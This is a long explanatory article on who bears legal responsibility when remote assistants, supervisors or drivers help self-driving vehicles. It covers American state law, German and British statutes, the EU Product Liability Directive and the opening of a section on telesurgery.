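When Waymo describes its agents as advisers, it uses the vocabulary of J3016, a standard that sorts automated vehicles into six levels. SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes it. J3016 centres on the "dynamic driving task", which includes steering, braking, accelerating and watching the road. Susanna Gallun, a lawyer and transport researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, explained to Yoshida how the standard defines remote drivers and remote assistants. A remote driver can operate the vehicle without sitting at its controls. A remote assistant guides the ADS when it cannot determine what to do, but does not perform the driving task. The assistant typically identifies an object, suggests a route or authorises the car to proceed.

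The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), a group of self-driving technology companies, goes further. Koopman quotes its guidance that remote assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions" such as the driving task. On this view the software drives throughout, and a wrong answer from an assistant is only bad information given to the driver. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate hearing that the company's staff in the Philippines give the car "an input" and that the car is always in charge of the driving task. The distinction is worth money because a company can argue that assistants who do not drive need no American driving licence, can work in a cheaper country and cannot be negligent as drivers.

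J3016 covers the school-bus question in Austin fairly well, since authorising a car to proceed is a typical example of assistance. But Koopman argues that identifying an object or reading a traffic signal is part of driving. He also points out that some safety work, such as dealing with the aftermath of a crash, lies outside the driving task. Safety is outside the standard's scope, he adds, and the standard was not written with the duty of care in mind. A court could use J3016 to understand who did what in an operations centre, but it would need tort law to decide whether the worker owed anyone a duty of care.

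### From a pedal to a prompt

In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman tests the industry's distinction on an imaginary shuttle that follows a fixed path, so the only decision left is whether to stop or go at traffic lights. He changes the operator's job one step at a time and asks who is responsible if the shuttle runs a red light and hits somebody.

1. The operator sits in the shuttle and uses an accelerator and a brake pedal.
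2. The operator moves to a remote centre, with a video feed and similar controls.
3. Two buttons on a touch screen, "stop" and "go", replace the pedals.
4. The software obeys the lights by itself, while the operator watches and corrects its mistakes.
5. When the software is unsure of the colour, it stops the shuttle and asks, "Is this light green or red?" The operator answers with the same two buttons.
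6. Nobody watches the shuttle between questions. A call centre connects an operator when one arises, and a machine-learning system turns the answer into movement.
7. The company renames the operator a "remote assistant" and changes nothing else.

The person at step 1 is plainly responsible. Koopman sees no obvious end to that responsibility in the later steps, only the company's claim that it has ended. He stresses that the software at step 6 will almost certainly move the vehicle when the operator presses "go", because that was the purpose of the request.

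He is convincing about step 7, since a new job title does not change what a button does. He is less convincing when he calls the operator a driver throughout, because the operator stops watching the road between steps 5 and 6. If the shuttle runs a red light without asking at step 5, the operator has failed at the job. If this happens at step 6, no operator is connected, so the fault lies with the software or the company. The operator's only remaining duty is to answer the shuttle's questions carefully.

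Koopman's list of six roles describes this better than the word "driver" does, and he calls driver versus non-driver the wrong question. On his list, the operator is still a supervisor at step 5 and becomes a decider at step 6. If the car requests guidance, the worker becomes a responder, who must find a reasonable solution in reasonable time. Standby staff must be alert enough to step in, but the company is responsible for employing enough of them. The maintainer must diagnose and repair faults correctly. The agent in Austin was also a decider. J3016 has no separate name for the decider or the supervisor.

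The industry replies that software makes the final decision if it can refuse advice. A motorist whose passenger says "you're clear" still has to look, and a court would normally blame the motorist. Waymo's video of a car waiting for a cyclist supports this argument, but records of how often its cars overrule their assistants would be better evidence. A car is checking the advice if it rejects one "go" in ten, but is effectively following instructions if it almost never rejects an answer about a signal.

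Even a genuine power to refuse the assistant's advice would not end the assistant's responsibility, because an injury can have more than one legal cause. American courts have faced a similar problem in cases where a motorist waved another driver or a pedestrian across the road and into danger. They disagree about when the waving motorist owes a duty of care, but some have held the motorist liable even though the other person could have stayed put. The case against a remote assistant is arguably stronger, because the assistant is paid to answer rather than volunteering, and the car requests help only when its software cannot resolve the situation alone.

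### Oklahoma and Texas: the software as operator

State legislatures have begun to decide who the driver is, though mostly for traffic enforcement. Koopman cites Oklahoma as a state where the computer is responsible if a software fault causes a crash or a traffic violation, which he calls laughable. A computer cannot pay a ticket, so the police would need to find an owner or a company to send it to. A rule that makes only the software responsible also places no duty on the remote worker who advises it, and leaves a court to decide who should compensate an injured pedestrian.

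Texas law is clearer about who gets the ticket. Previously, the owner of the automated driving system (ADS) counted as the operator "solely for the purpose" of judging compliance with traffic laws. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807*, passed in 2025, makes the ADS the operator whenever it is engaged, "including for purposes of" judging compliance. Any citation goes to the company that holds the state's authorisation to run the car commercially, or to the owner if the car has no such authorisation.

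In a lawsuit, a company could argue that the change from "solely" to "including" makes the software the operator for every purpose, so no person was operating the car negligently. But the act does not mention damages, negligence or product liability, and courts usually expect a legislature to be explicit when it abolishes a long-standing right to sue. The act also requires liability insurance and applies the insurance rules for ride-hailing drivers to robotaxis, which suggests the legislature thought someone could be liable for how the cars drove.

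The legislature also deleted a phrase requiring the software to drive "without any intervention or supervision by a human operator". It is now harder for a claimant to argue that a car that waits for a human's answer falls outside the law on automated vehicles.

Texas law barely addresses remote staff. Its automated vehicle act defines a "human driver" as a person in the vehicle. When the City of Austin asked how the state's licensing rules apply to remotely operated cars, the Texas DMV replied in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) that a remote operator does not fit this definition. If a remote worker takes over the steering, the ADS is presumably no longer engaged either, so neither of the act's definitions covers the person driving. A court would probably fall back on the general traffic code, which treats whoever drives or physically controls a vehicle as its operator.

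The licensing rules took effect in February 2026, and companies have needed an authorisation since 28 May. An applicant lists its vehicles and states that they can obey traffic law, record data, reach a minimal risk condition and meet the insurance requirements. It does not have to report how many remote staff it employs, where they work, how it trains them or how many cars each one helps. The closest the act comes to regulating remote staff is requiring a plan that tells emergency services how to contact a "fleet support specialist" while the car is running. Dallas wanted applicants to submit their crash history, but the department said it had no authority to require that.

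An authorisation is free and does not expire. According to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, the department is unlikely to act against a company unless its driving has caused, or could cause, serious bodily injury or death. The department must first give the company time to correct the problem. If the company appeals and no hearing takes place within the legal time limit, the company automatically gets its authorisation back. If a remote assistant wrongly cleared a car to pass a school bus, the company might therefore receive a ticket, but it would not have broken any Texas rule on remote staff.

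Alabama took the opposite approach. Gallun told Yoshida that its law makes a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle the operator for traffic and criminal purposes, just like a driver in the cab. Drink-driving laws and the duty to report an accident could apply to that person, and the employer can still be vicariously liable. This helps a claimant when somebody was steering remotely, but it helps less if the worker only typed "No", because the claimant would first have to show that answering a question counts as operating the vehicle.

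### California: notices to companies and rules for staff

Since 2012, California's Vehicle Code has defined the operator of an autonomous vehicle as the person in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". Under the code, a "person" can be a company. The operator of an empty robotaxi is therefore probably the company that sent it out, rather than a remote assistant who answered one question during its trip.

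Since July 2026, police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance, which record the alleged violation, the time and place, and the number plate (Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*). The manufacturer has 72 hours to pass the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). These notices work more like official complaints than tickets, although *Driverless cars can now get citations*, a television news report (Rodriguez, 2026), describes them as tickets. They matter mainly because, according to Greenberg Traurig, the DMV considers them when making decisions about permits.

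A notice does not prove much in a lawsuit. FindLaw's *California Code, Vehicle Code* (2025) states that the notice creates no presumption that the car is unsafe and that the manufacturer can still contest the violation. An injured person could use the officer's observations as a starting point, but would still have to prove the violation in court.

The DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A background paper from the California State Assembly (2026) calls them the most significant update since the state first permitted driverless testing in 2018. The department can now limit how many cars a company runs, or where, how fast and in what weather they drive, so it no longer has to choose between a warning and a suspension. It can still revoke a permit if the cars pose an "unreasonable risk". The legal blog Inside Global Tech notes that the rules do not define this term.

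Unlike Texas, California regulates remote staff directly. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires manufacturers that support their deployed cars remotely to follow the state's qualification and training rules for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The department deliberately matched its definitions to J3016 (California DMV, *Initial Statement of Reasons*, 2025). So it accepts the industry's distinction between driving and assisting, but evidently considers assistants relevant to safety. A claimant could argue that a company that skipped the required training failed to take reasonable care.

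Greenberg Traurig reports that the state also requires two-way voice links in cars and a dedicated company hotline for emergency services, so that remote staff can be reached in an emergency. Companies must also be able to clear their cars from an area within two minutes of a police request. *California Will Fine Robotaxi Companies If Their Vehicles Block First Responders* (Moon, October 2026) reports a new penalty for blocking emergency crews for more than half an hour. These rules give companies a reason to keep enough people on duty, although they reward quick responses more directly than correct ones.

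California does not settle civil liability either. A manufacturer must show that it has insurance, a bond or enough of its own funds to pay court judgments for deaths, injuries and property damage that its cars cause. The state clearly expects lawsuits, but its rules do not specify whether plaintiffs should allege negligence or a defective product.

### Bills in Congress

Congress has no plan to settle the question soon. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which Representative Robert Latta introduced in February, passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11. It would require manufacturers to submit a detailed "safety case" to NHTSA and would override some state bans. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, it would not create new liability rules or protect even compliant manufacturers from ordinary lawsuits. The bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in May 2026, and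 the firm expected further changes.

Senators Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a rival bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, in December 2025. It focuses on safety and on limiting where automated cars may operate. As Greenberg Traurig describes them, neither bill would settle whether a remote assistant owes a duty of care, so state courts will probably be the first to decide.

### A wrong answer and an injured child

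Suppose a robotaxi in Texas stops opposite a school bus and sends a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals are active, as a Waymo car did in Austin. The assistant, who works for a contractor, looks at the picture for four seconds and answers "No". The car sets off and hits an eight-year-old girl crossing in front of the bus. Her losses come to $2 million. The police cite the robotaxi company, but the citation does not compensate her.

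Her lawyers could begin with the assistant's negligence. They would need the video exactly as it appeared on the assistant's screen, the wording of the question, the time of the answer and the delay on the link. If the video showed flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, the answer was careless. Phone records might show that the assistant was distracted. To prove causation, an expert could replay the car's sensor data through the same software with the answer changed to "Yes". If the simulated car stays where it is, the wrong answer was a cause of the collision.

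The assistant's lawyers would first argue that an adviser owes no duty to people on the road. The girl's lawyers could respond that, under an established rule, someone who takes on a safety task for another party may owe a duty to the people the task protects. The assistant need not be a driver for that rule to apply. The assistant would have a better defence if the picture was blurred and the screen offered only "Yes" and "No". A careful person might still have answered "Yes" to be safe, but a jury could reasonably put more of the blame on whoever designed the screen.

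The contractor would be vicariously liable as the assistant's employer, and the robotaxi company would say it never employed the assistant. The plaintiff's lawyers would look for evidence that the company controlled the work in detail, for example by writing the scripts, timing the answers and deciding who could stay on the job. If the company had enough control, a court might treat it as an employer too. The company could also argue that Texas law names the software as the operator, but that should not defeat the claim, because an employer is liable for careless work even when the work is not driving.

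She could also sue the company for its own negligence, which may be her best claim because it does not depend on the assistant's fault. Her lawyers would ask for the error rate on school-bus questions, the number of requests per worker, training records and reports of earlier incidents. The companies refused to give Senator Markey much of this, but a judge can make them hand it over, usually under a confidentiality order. If the company knew that its cars had passed other buses and still let one worker clear a car to pass with a single click, the jury could find that it should have required a second opinion.

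The company would probably answer that it followed industry practice and that its cars crash less often than human drivers. Both points are relevant, but a low average crash rate does not excuse failing to fix a known problem when the fix was inexpensive. The company's own paperwork could also weaken its defence. Gallun notes that the AVSC's guidance and the process audits by TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, treat remote assistance programmes as a safety function. In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Koopman observes that executives who deny that assistants have a safety role also like to talk about how closely they monitor those assistants. A company that advertises its audits will struggle to persuade a jury that remote assistance has nothing to do with safety.

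Product liability would be the most expensive route. In Texas a claimant who alleges a defective design must prove that a safer, feasible alternative existed. The claimant could argue that the car should have been designed to wait until the bus folded in its stop arms and drove away, or that the system should have included an "unsure" button that kept the car stationary. Proving that either would have worked without causing other dangers would take software experts and access to the code. The manufacturer would say that the software worked as designed and that a human gave it the wrong answer.

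A company that builds its own software and runs its own cars might also argue that it sells rides rather than a product. The girl's lawyers could reply that putting the car to commercial use on public roads should be enough for product liability to apply. If the court agreed with the company, she could only claim negligence, which companies supposedly prefer to avoid.

The division of fault could decide how much she collects. In Texas, a defendant whose share is more than 50% may have to pay the whole award, while the others generally pay only their own shares. If the jury puts 55% of the fault on the robotaxi company, she can collect the full $2 million from it. If the jury puts 45% on the company, it owes $900,000 and she has to pursue the others for the rest. The company therefore has good reason to blame the contractor's assistant. Texas, like Florida, also lets juries assign fault to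 people outside the lawsuit. If the assistant and the contractor were both abroad, she might never collect their share.

### Whether victims are left with only product liability

Koopman argues that companies using this technology are "immune to tort negligence lawsuits" because negligence applies to people, not products. Gallun comes close to agreeing, saying that when a state such as Texas names the software as operator, product and enterprise theories of liability replace traditional driver-based liability.

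Koopman's claim is too strong as a description of the law. A company is a legal person and can be negligent in how it trains staff, assigns work or decides that a car is ready for the road. The Texas act does not remove those negligence claims, and Gallun herself includes negligent deployment among claimants' arguments. Greenberg Traurig lists the remote operator among the parties a court could find at fault in a crash involving a driverless car. The school-bus case also involves an identifiable person who gave a wrong answer. The girl may be better off than if the software had misread the bus without asking anyone, because in that case she could blame only the company's decisions or the product.

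His point about what she would have to prove is stronger. If a human taxi driver had passed the bus, her lawyers could have shown the jury a video and the statute that requires drivers to stop, and the breach alone might have established negligence. In Texas, the operator that broke the law is software, so she may not be able to prove negligence this way. She has a better chance in California, where the company itself may be the operator.

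Her lawyers could afford to replay the software and question the remote workstation's designers for a $2 million claim, but probably not for a broken wrist. In that case, her parents might have to take whatever the company offered.

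## Germany and Britain: statutes that define the remote human's duties

An injured pedestrian with a small claim is much better off in Germany, where the keeper of a motor vehicle, usually its owner or the company that runs it, must pay for injuries it causes in operation, even if nobody was careless. The pedestrian can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. When Germany legalised driverless vehicles in 2021, it kept this rule and created a new legal role for the person who helps the vehicle from outside. Britain also makes an insurer pay first, but its *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* places duties on companies rather than on individual remote workers, and its main parts are not yet in force.

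### The technical supervisor

Sections 1d to 1l of Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (2003), cover vehicles that drive themselves within an area the authorities have approved. Each vehicle needs a "technical supervision" (*Technische Aufsicht*), which the act defines as a natural person, not a company, who can switch off the vehicle's autonomous driving and approve manoeuvres for it.

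The technical supervisor does not have to watch the road. The vehicle must be able to drive without constant monitoring and detect its own limits. In Koopman's list of roles, the technical supervisor is mostly a decider or a responder, not a supervisor.

Suppose a removal van blocks the lane beside a solid white line, which the vehicle may not cross.

1. The vehicle recognises that it can continue only by breaking traffic law. It stops in the safest place it can find and switches on its hazard lights, which is how the act defines a minimal risk condition.
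2. It suggests a manoeuvre, such as crossing the line to pass the van, and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it.
3. The supervisor assesses the suggestion. They must approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.
4. The vehicle carries out the manoeuvre itself.

If something else prevents the vehicle from handling a situation by itself, it can prompt the supervisor to specify a manoeuvre instead. The vehicle must check the instruction and stop safely if following it would endanger people.

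The vehicle must also report any impairment of its functions immediately and send signals about its status. If it needs an approval or needs to be switched off, it must signal this early enough for someone to respond. The supervisor must switch off the autonomous driving as soon as the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, and passengers can switch it off too. Once the vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition, the supervisor must contact the passengers without delay and take the steps needed to protect traffic.

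These rules would have helped the remote agent in Austin if the image was unclear. A German supervisor is required to approve a manoeuvre only if the data are good enough to judge it, so a supervisor who cannot see whether a school bus's lights are flashing may leave the vehicle where it is. The requirement that the vehicle reject dangerous instructions would have helped less, because the car in Austin could not reliably detect that the agent's answer was wrong.

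The German rules also might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. Cruise's car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, which German law expects a vehicle to do by itself. The act does not require a human to confirm that nobody is trapped underneath before the vehicle moves.

Still, the act covers all four parts of meaningful oversight. The supervisor must receive data and warnings in time, have a way to intervene and be qualified. However, the list of duties does not specify how many seconds count as enough time or set a maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. The keeper must ensure that the supervisor's tasks are carried out, so a company that gave one person too many vehicles would be breaching its own duty.

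A 2022 ordinance requires the supervisor to have a technical background, such as an engineering degree or a state technician's certificate, as well as a driving licence and training on the system. The manufacturer must offer that training, and the Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA) can ask the keeper for the supervisor's name and proof of qualifications. These requirements are far stricter than Waymo's, which call for a local driving licence for its agents in the Philippines. An engineer may understand a fault message better than most people, but is not obviously better at judging whether it is safe to pass a removal van.

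There is little experience of how these duties work in regular service. According to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), a report by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), no vehicle in Germany had a Level 4 operating permit on 27 April 2026. Level 4 vehicles drive themselves within set conditions and can reach a safe state without a human. Many German cities had trials of such vehicles. A 2026 amendment to the Road Traffic Act should make regular services easier to start because it accepts an EU type approval in place of the German permit, but it did not change the supervisor's duties.

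### Who pays in Germany

The keeper's liability is strict. The only general defence is force majeure, an extraordinary external event that nobody could have prevented, and a software fault does not normally qualify. For automated driving, the law doubles the limit on this liability for personal injury to €10 million. A claimant who can prove negligence may recover more.

An ordinary driver is also liable unless they can show that they took proper care. But according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, the law does not presume that the technical supervisor was at fault, so the injured person has to prove that the supervisor carelessly broke one of their duties. That is reasonable, since the supervisor may have known nothing about the vehicle until it sent a request for help.

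The supervisor is unlikely to pay in any case, because the keeper must buy additional liability insurance that covers the supervisor (Library of Congress, 2021). German employment law also limits what employers can recover from workers who make ordinary mistakes.

Under strict liability, a German keeper owes the victim the same amount no matter who employs the supervisor. This removes the incentive, seen in the Florida and Texas cases, to blame a contractor's worker.

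The keeper's insurer may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste warn that such claims are slow and often fail, because software faults are hard to prove and insurers have limited access to the data. If the manufacturer is a separate company from the keeper, it may therefore avoid paying for a badly designed alert. The keeper would then pay higher premiums, even though it might not be able to redesign the alert.

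To make proof easier, the act requires the keeper to store data about each intervention by the supervisor, as well as about accidents, near misses and disruptions. The data include the delay and bandwidth of the connection, the times when the supervisor approved manoeuvres, and commands sent to the vehicle from outside. People with a legal claim can demand the records they need from the keeper. This is much more information than the American companies were willing to give Senator Markey. But the list of required data does not expressly include the picture on the supervisor's screen, which would be the best evidence of whether an approval was careless.

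### Remote drivers in Germany

The 2021 law did not allow remote driving. The Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's presentation *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024) sums up the original approach as "No driver" and "No remote driving". A separate regulation has allowed remote driving since 1 December 2025, as a five-year trial (CMS's *Fernlenk-Verordnung ermöglicht teleoperiertes Fahren*). One early user is Vay, a Berlin car-sharing company whose remote drivers can bring a rental car to the customer's door, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*.

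The *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), published in the federal law gazette, treats the remote driver quite differently from a technical supervisor.

| | Technical supervisor | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Approves or specifies manoeuvres and can switch off autonomous driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes |
| Legal status | Not a driver | The vehicle's driver |
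| Employer | The keeper must ensure that somebody does the job | Must be the keeper's own employee |
| Main requirements | Technical qualification, driving licence and training | Aged 21 or over, licensed for three years, trained and medically fit |
| Fault in a civil claim | The claimant must prove it | The law presumes it, but the driver can disprove it |

A remote driver counts as the driver while controlling the vehicle and while they ought to be controlling it, so somebody who leaves the workstation mid-trip remains responsible. Remote drivers must be physically in Germany, meet the health standards for drivers who carry passengers, and have no more than three penalty points. The employment rule prevents a company from limiting its liability by hiring remote drivers through another firm.

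The regulation also treats latency as the distance the vehicle travels without the remote driver's control because of the delay. At 50 km/h, a delay of 200 milliseconds is 2.8 metres. A figure in metres is easier to compare with the distance to a pedestrian than one in milliseconds. Training must cover the causes and effects of latency, how to compensate for it, and the motion sickness that some people get from driving by video.

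Keepers must show that they have enough qualified remote drivers, and must give the KBA access to software and algorithms if it asks. They must also fund independent research into how remote driving affects traffic and the remote drivers. The final report is due 36 months after the vehicle is registered, so the authorities should have some evidence about workload before they decide whether to extend the trial.

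The presumption of fault could be hard on a remote driver whose video feed freezes just before a crash. The driver can escape liability by showing that they took proper care, but the employer holds most of the records that would prove it.

### Britain regulates the companies

Britain began by legislating for compensation in the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018. The insurer must pay first when a vehicle that was driving itself causes an accident, even if the vehicle was only partly the cause. Injured people do not have to prove negligence or a defect, but they may receive less if they were partly to blame.

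The 2024 Act adds a system for approving vehicles and holding companies responsible for them. The system depends on a narrow definition of self-driving, which requires that equipment control the vehicle and that no individual be monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Under this definition, a vehicle is not driving itself if a remote worker has to watch the road and be ready to brake.

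Every approved vehicle would have an authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), usually the manufacturer or software developer, which would vouch for the vehicle's safety and remain responsible for how it drives. A vehicle that travels without a responsible person on board would also need a licensed operator, a company that oversees the journey and deals with problems such as breakdowns. The same company could be both the ASDE and the operator.

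Some vehicles would instead have a "user in charge", a person who sits where they could take control but is not driving. This person could not be convicted of dangerous driving, for example, because of what the vehicle did while driving itself. The immunity ends if the vehicle asks the user to take over and they fail to do so in the time allowed. The user also keeps duties unrelated to how the vehicle drives, such as having insurance. Anyone who relies on the immunity in court must prove they qualify for it (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). According to the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, primary responsibility moves to the ASDE. In practice, the ASDE would usually face a regulator's fine or lose its authorisation rather than stand trial for dangerous driving.

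A remote worker cannot be a user in charge, because a user in charge must be inside the vehicle. A remote assistant who only answers questions is not driving, so they do not need the user in charge's immunity. Unlike German law, the Act gives the assistant no personal list of duties. The licensed operator must provide adequate oversight, and regulations will supply the details. This makes it harder for a company to blame the assistant unfairly, but it also means that the assistant's right to useful data and enough time will depend on regulations and licence conditions.

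The British approach could discourage close supervision. A company that asks staff to watch every junction and be ready to stop the vehicle risks making them drivers and taking the vehicle outside the Act. That result is sensible if the software often needs quick human correction, because such a vehicle should not count as self-driving. But it also gives companies with reliable vehicles a reason not to have staff watch them as an extra precaution.

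### The Law Commission on remote driving

The 2024 Act does not create a licensing system for remote driving, although the Law Commission had recommended one in February 2023. The Commission found the existing law unclear. British regulations require drivers to have proper control and a full view of the road but do not specify whether a video screen can provide that view.

As an immediate step, it recommended prohibiting remote driving beyond the driver's line of sight unless a safety driver is in the vehicle or the company has special approval. In the longer term, companies would need a licence. It also recommended banning remote drivers abroad from driving British vehicles, because the authorities would struggle to inspect a foreign control room or prosecute the people in it.

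The Commission did not want courts to convict remote drivers for faults beyond their control, such as a lost connection or an equipment defect they could not have noticed. It proposed a defence that would protect, for example, a driver whose screen suddenly went blank. The licensed company would be responsible for these faults and could be fined, lose its licence or, in serious cases, be prosecuted.

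It also recommended that people injured by a remotely driven vehicle should receive compensation without having to prove fault. The 2018 Act does not cover them, because a vehicle with a human driver is not driving itself.

### What is in force in Britain

The insurance rules in the 2018 Act have been in force since April 2021, but they apply only to vehicles the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. Most of the 2024 Act starts only when ministers make regulations, according to its official commencement note. Only the general provisions in Part 7 took effect as soon as the Act passed.

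Sections 55 and 56, which extend rules on tampering and vehicle parts to software, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*). Most of Part 5, which introduces permits for automated passenger services, followed on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. Restrictions on the marketing of automated vehicles will apply from 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*). They reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, which might have limited the kind of advertising the plaintiffs complained about in the Tesla case.

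The government plans to implement the full system in 2027. The parts still to come include vehicle authorisation, operator licensing and immunity for the user in charge.

### A lost connection in a live lane

Suppose a robotaxi is carrying a passenger along a dual carriageway at night when its mobile connection fails. It stops in the left lane in Britain, or the right lane in Germany, and switches on its hazard lights, although there is a lay-by 100 metres ahead. Two minutes later, a motorcyclist riding slightly too fast hits it and breaks a leg.

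In Germany, the keeper's insurer would pay first. Courts generally treat a vehicle that has stopped in traffic as still in operation, so strict liability applies. The keeper could argue that the network failure was force majeure, but that would probably fail because the law provides for connection failures and requires the vehicle to handle them. The court would take the motorcyclist's speed into account and could also make a deduction for the risk that the motorcycle itself created.

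The insurer's best claim for reimbursement would be against the manufacturer. German law requires a vehicle that loses its connection to stop in the safest place possible, so stopping was not a defect, but stopping in a live lane with a lay-by just ahead might be. The stored data should show when the connection failed and where the vehicle was. A claim against the network provider would depend on what the provider had promised, and few mobile contracts guarantee an unbroken signal.

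The supervisor could not move the vehicle without a connection, but might still have been able to call the police. If the control room's screen showed the vehicle's last position and the supervisor ignored it, the supervisor may have broken the duty to protect traffic. The motorcyclist would also need to prove that a prompt call would have prevented the collision, which is doubtful given that there were only two minutes. The compulsory insurance is meant to cover the supervisor's liability anyway, so the insurer would have little chance of recovering the money from the supervisor.

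A German prosecutor could consider charging the supervisor, an engineer, or a manager who had ignored earlier failures with negligent bodily injury. The supervisor has a good defence if the connection left them unable to act. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, although it can fine them.

In Britain, if the 2024 Act were fully in force, the insurer would again pay first and could reduce the payment because of the motorcyclist's speed. It might argue that a stationary vehicle was not "driving itself" or did not cause the accident. Neither argument is strong, because the software had stopped the vehicle there and was still in control, and the 2018 Act covers accidents that the vehicle only partly caused.

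The insurer could seek reimbursement from the ASDE if the ASDE's software chose a bad place to stop. It could also make a negligence claim against a licensed operator that had no plan for lost connections, unless the insurer's policy covers that operator. The mobile network is less likely to owe the motorcyclist a duty of care.

Nobody on board was driving, so there would be no driver to prosecute. The regulator could fine the ASDE or the operator, or suspend its authorisation or licence. The 2024 Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, and the manager the company named as responsible for that information can also be liable. The company's position would be much worse if it had hidden a series of similar stops from the regulator. It is already an offence for a person in charge of a vehicle to leave it in a dangerous position, but a prosecutor would struggle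 to show that a remote worker with no connection was in charge.

The two countries differ more if a remote driver was steering when the connection failed. In Germany, the keeper would still have to pay, and the remote driver would have to disprove fault. In Britain, the motorcyclist would have to prove that somebody was negligent. If the remote driver did nothing wrong and the company had bought the best connection available, the motorcyclist would get no compensation from either, which is the gap the Law Commission wanted to close.

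### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The German insurer's claim against the manufacturer should become easier for newer vehicles. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. Older vehicles stay under the old rules. Two fleets with identical software could therefore face different liability rules if one launched in the summer of 2026 and the other in the spring of 2027.

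The directive explicitly defines software as a product. Lawyers had argued for years over whether the old directive covered software, according to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste. A supplier that writes the driving software can now be liable alongside the carmaker. A company that develops a robotaxi for its own use can also be liable, which largely defeats the American argument that a robotaxi company sells rides rather than a product. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect that arises later from an update, or from its failure to provide a necessary security update.

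According to the directive's preamble, internet access is not part of the product, so the manufacturer is not liable merely because the network failed. But a product that does not remain safe when it loses its connection may be defective. The dispute in the robotaxi case would therefore be about the choice of stopping place rather than the failed signal.

The new rules on evidence may matter more than the definition of a product. German courts have no general equivalent of the American requirement that each side hand over large quantities of documents before trial. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The motorcyclist's insurer could ask for the software's record of why it rejected the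 lay-by.

The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but a court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence that the court ordered.
- The product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

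If the claimant has shown a defect and the damage is of a kind that the defect typically causes, the court must also presume the causal link. For very complex products, if proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions.

The motorcyclist's lawyers could rely on the requirement to stop in the safest possible place. If they proved that the vehicle could have reached the lay-by safely, the court could presume a defect, and the manufacturer would have to disprove it. The lawyers would not have to find the faulty code. An insurer that has compensated an injured person can take over the claim and rely on the same presumptions.

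The directive does not turn a remote supervisor's mistake into a product defect, so a claim against a supervisor who carelessly approves a dangerous manoeuvre is still one of negligence. But if a misleading alert contributed to the mistake, the supervisor's share of the fault does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. The manufacturer would have to pay and then seek a contribution. This gives it a stronger reason to improve what the supervisor sees, at least if a claimant can show that the display or alert is part of the product.

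Member states have until 9 December 2026 to transpose the directive. Germany's justice ministry published a draft act to modernise product liability law on 11 September 2025, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste still described it as a ministry draft on 28 May 2026. If Germany misses the deadline, an injured person could not normally enforce the directive directly against a private company. German courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they could. They might be able to interpret the word "product" that way, but it would be much harder to read a new duty to disclose evidence into an act from 1989.

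## Telesurgery: dividing liability among surgeon, hospital, network and manufacturer

In telesurgery, a surgeon operates through a robot from another building, city or country. A robotaxi that loses its connection can usually stop and wait for help, but if a surgical robot stops, the patient may keep bleeding. Telesurgery therefore needs people beside the patient who can finish the operation. Their presence makes the surgery much safer, but it also makes it harder to decide who should have acted when something goes wrong.

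In ordinary robotic surgery, the surgeon already sits a few metres from the patient, at a console that shows a magnified picture from a camera inside the patient's body. The surgeon, rather than the robot, chooses what to cut, and uses hand controls to guide the instruments on the robot's arms.

### How a remote operation works

Telesurgery replaces the cable between console and robot with a long-distance network. In the system that Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of urological telesurgery compared with local surgery*, tested in China, the console stands in the surgeon's hospital and a four-armed robot stands beside the patient in another. Each movement makes a round trip:

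1. The console converts the movement of the surgeon's hands into data.
2. The network carries the data to the patient's hospital, where the robot's arms copy the movement.
3. The camera inside the patient sends video back.
4. The surgeon sees the result and adjusts the next movement.

An instrument moving at 20 mm per second travels 0.9 mm in 45 milliseconds but 6 mm in 300 milliseconds, far enough to cut a vein the surgeon meant to avoid.

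The patient's hospital supplies an anaesthetist, nurses and usually a surgeon. A second connection lets the two teams see and hear each other. *Clinical practice guidelines for telesurgery 2022* (Mori, Hirano and colleagues, 2024), the English version of the Japan Surgical Society's guidance, requires this connection to be separate from the robot's line, so that the teams can still talk if that line fails.

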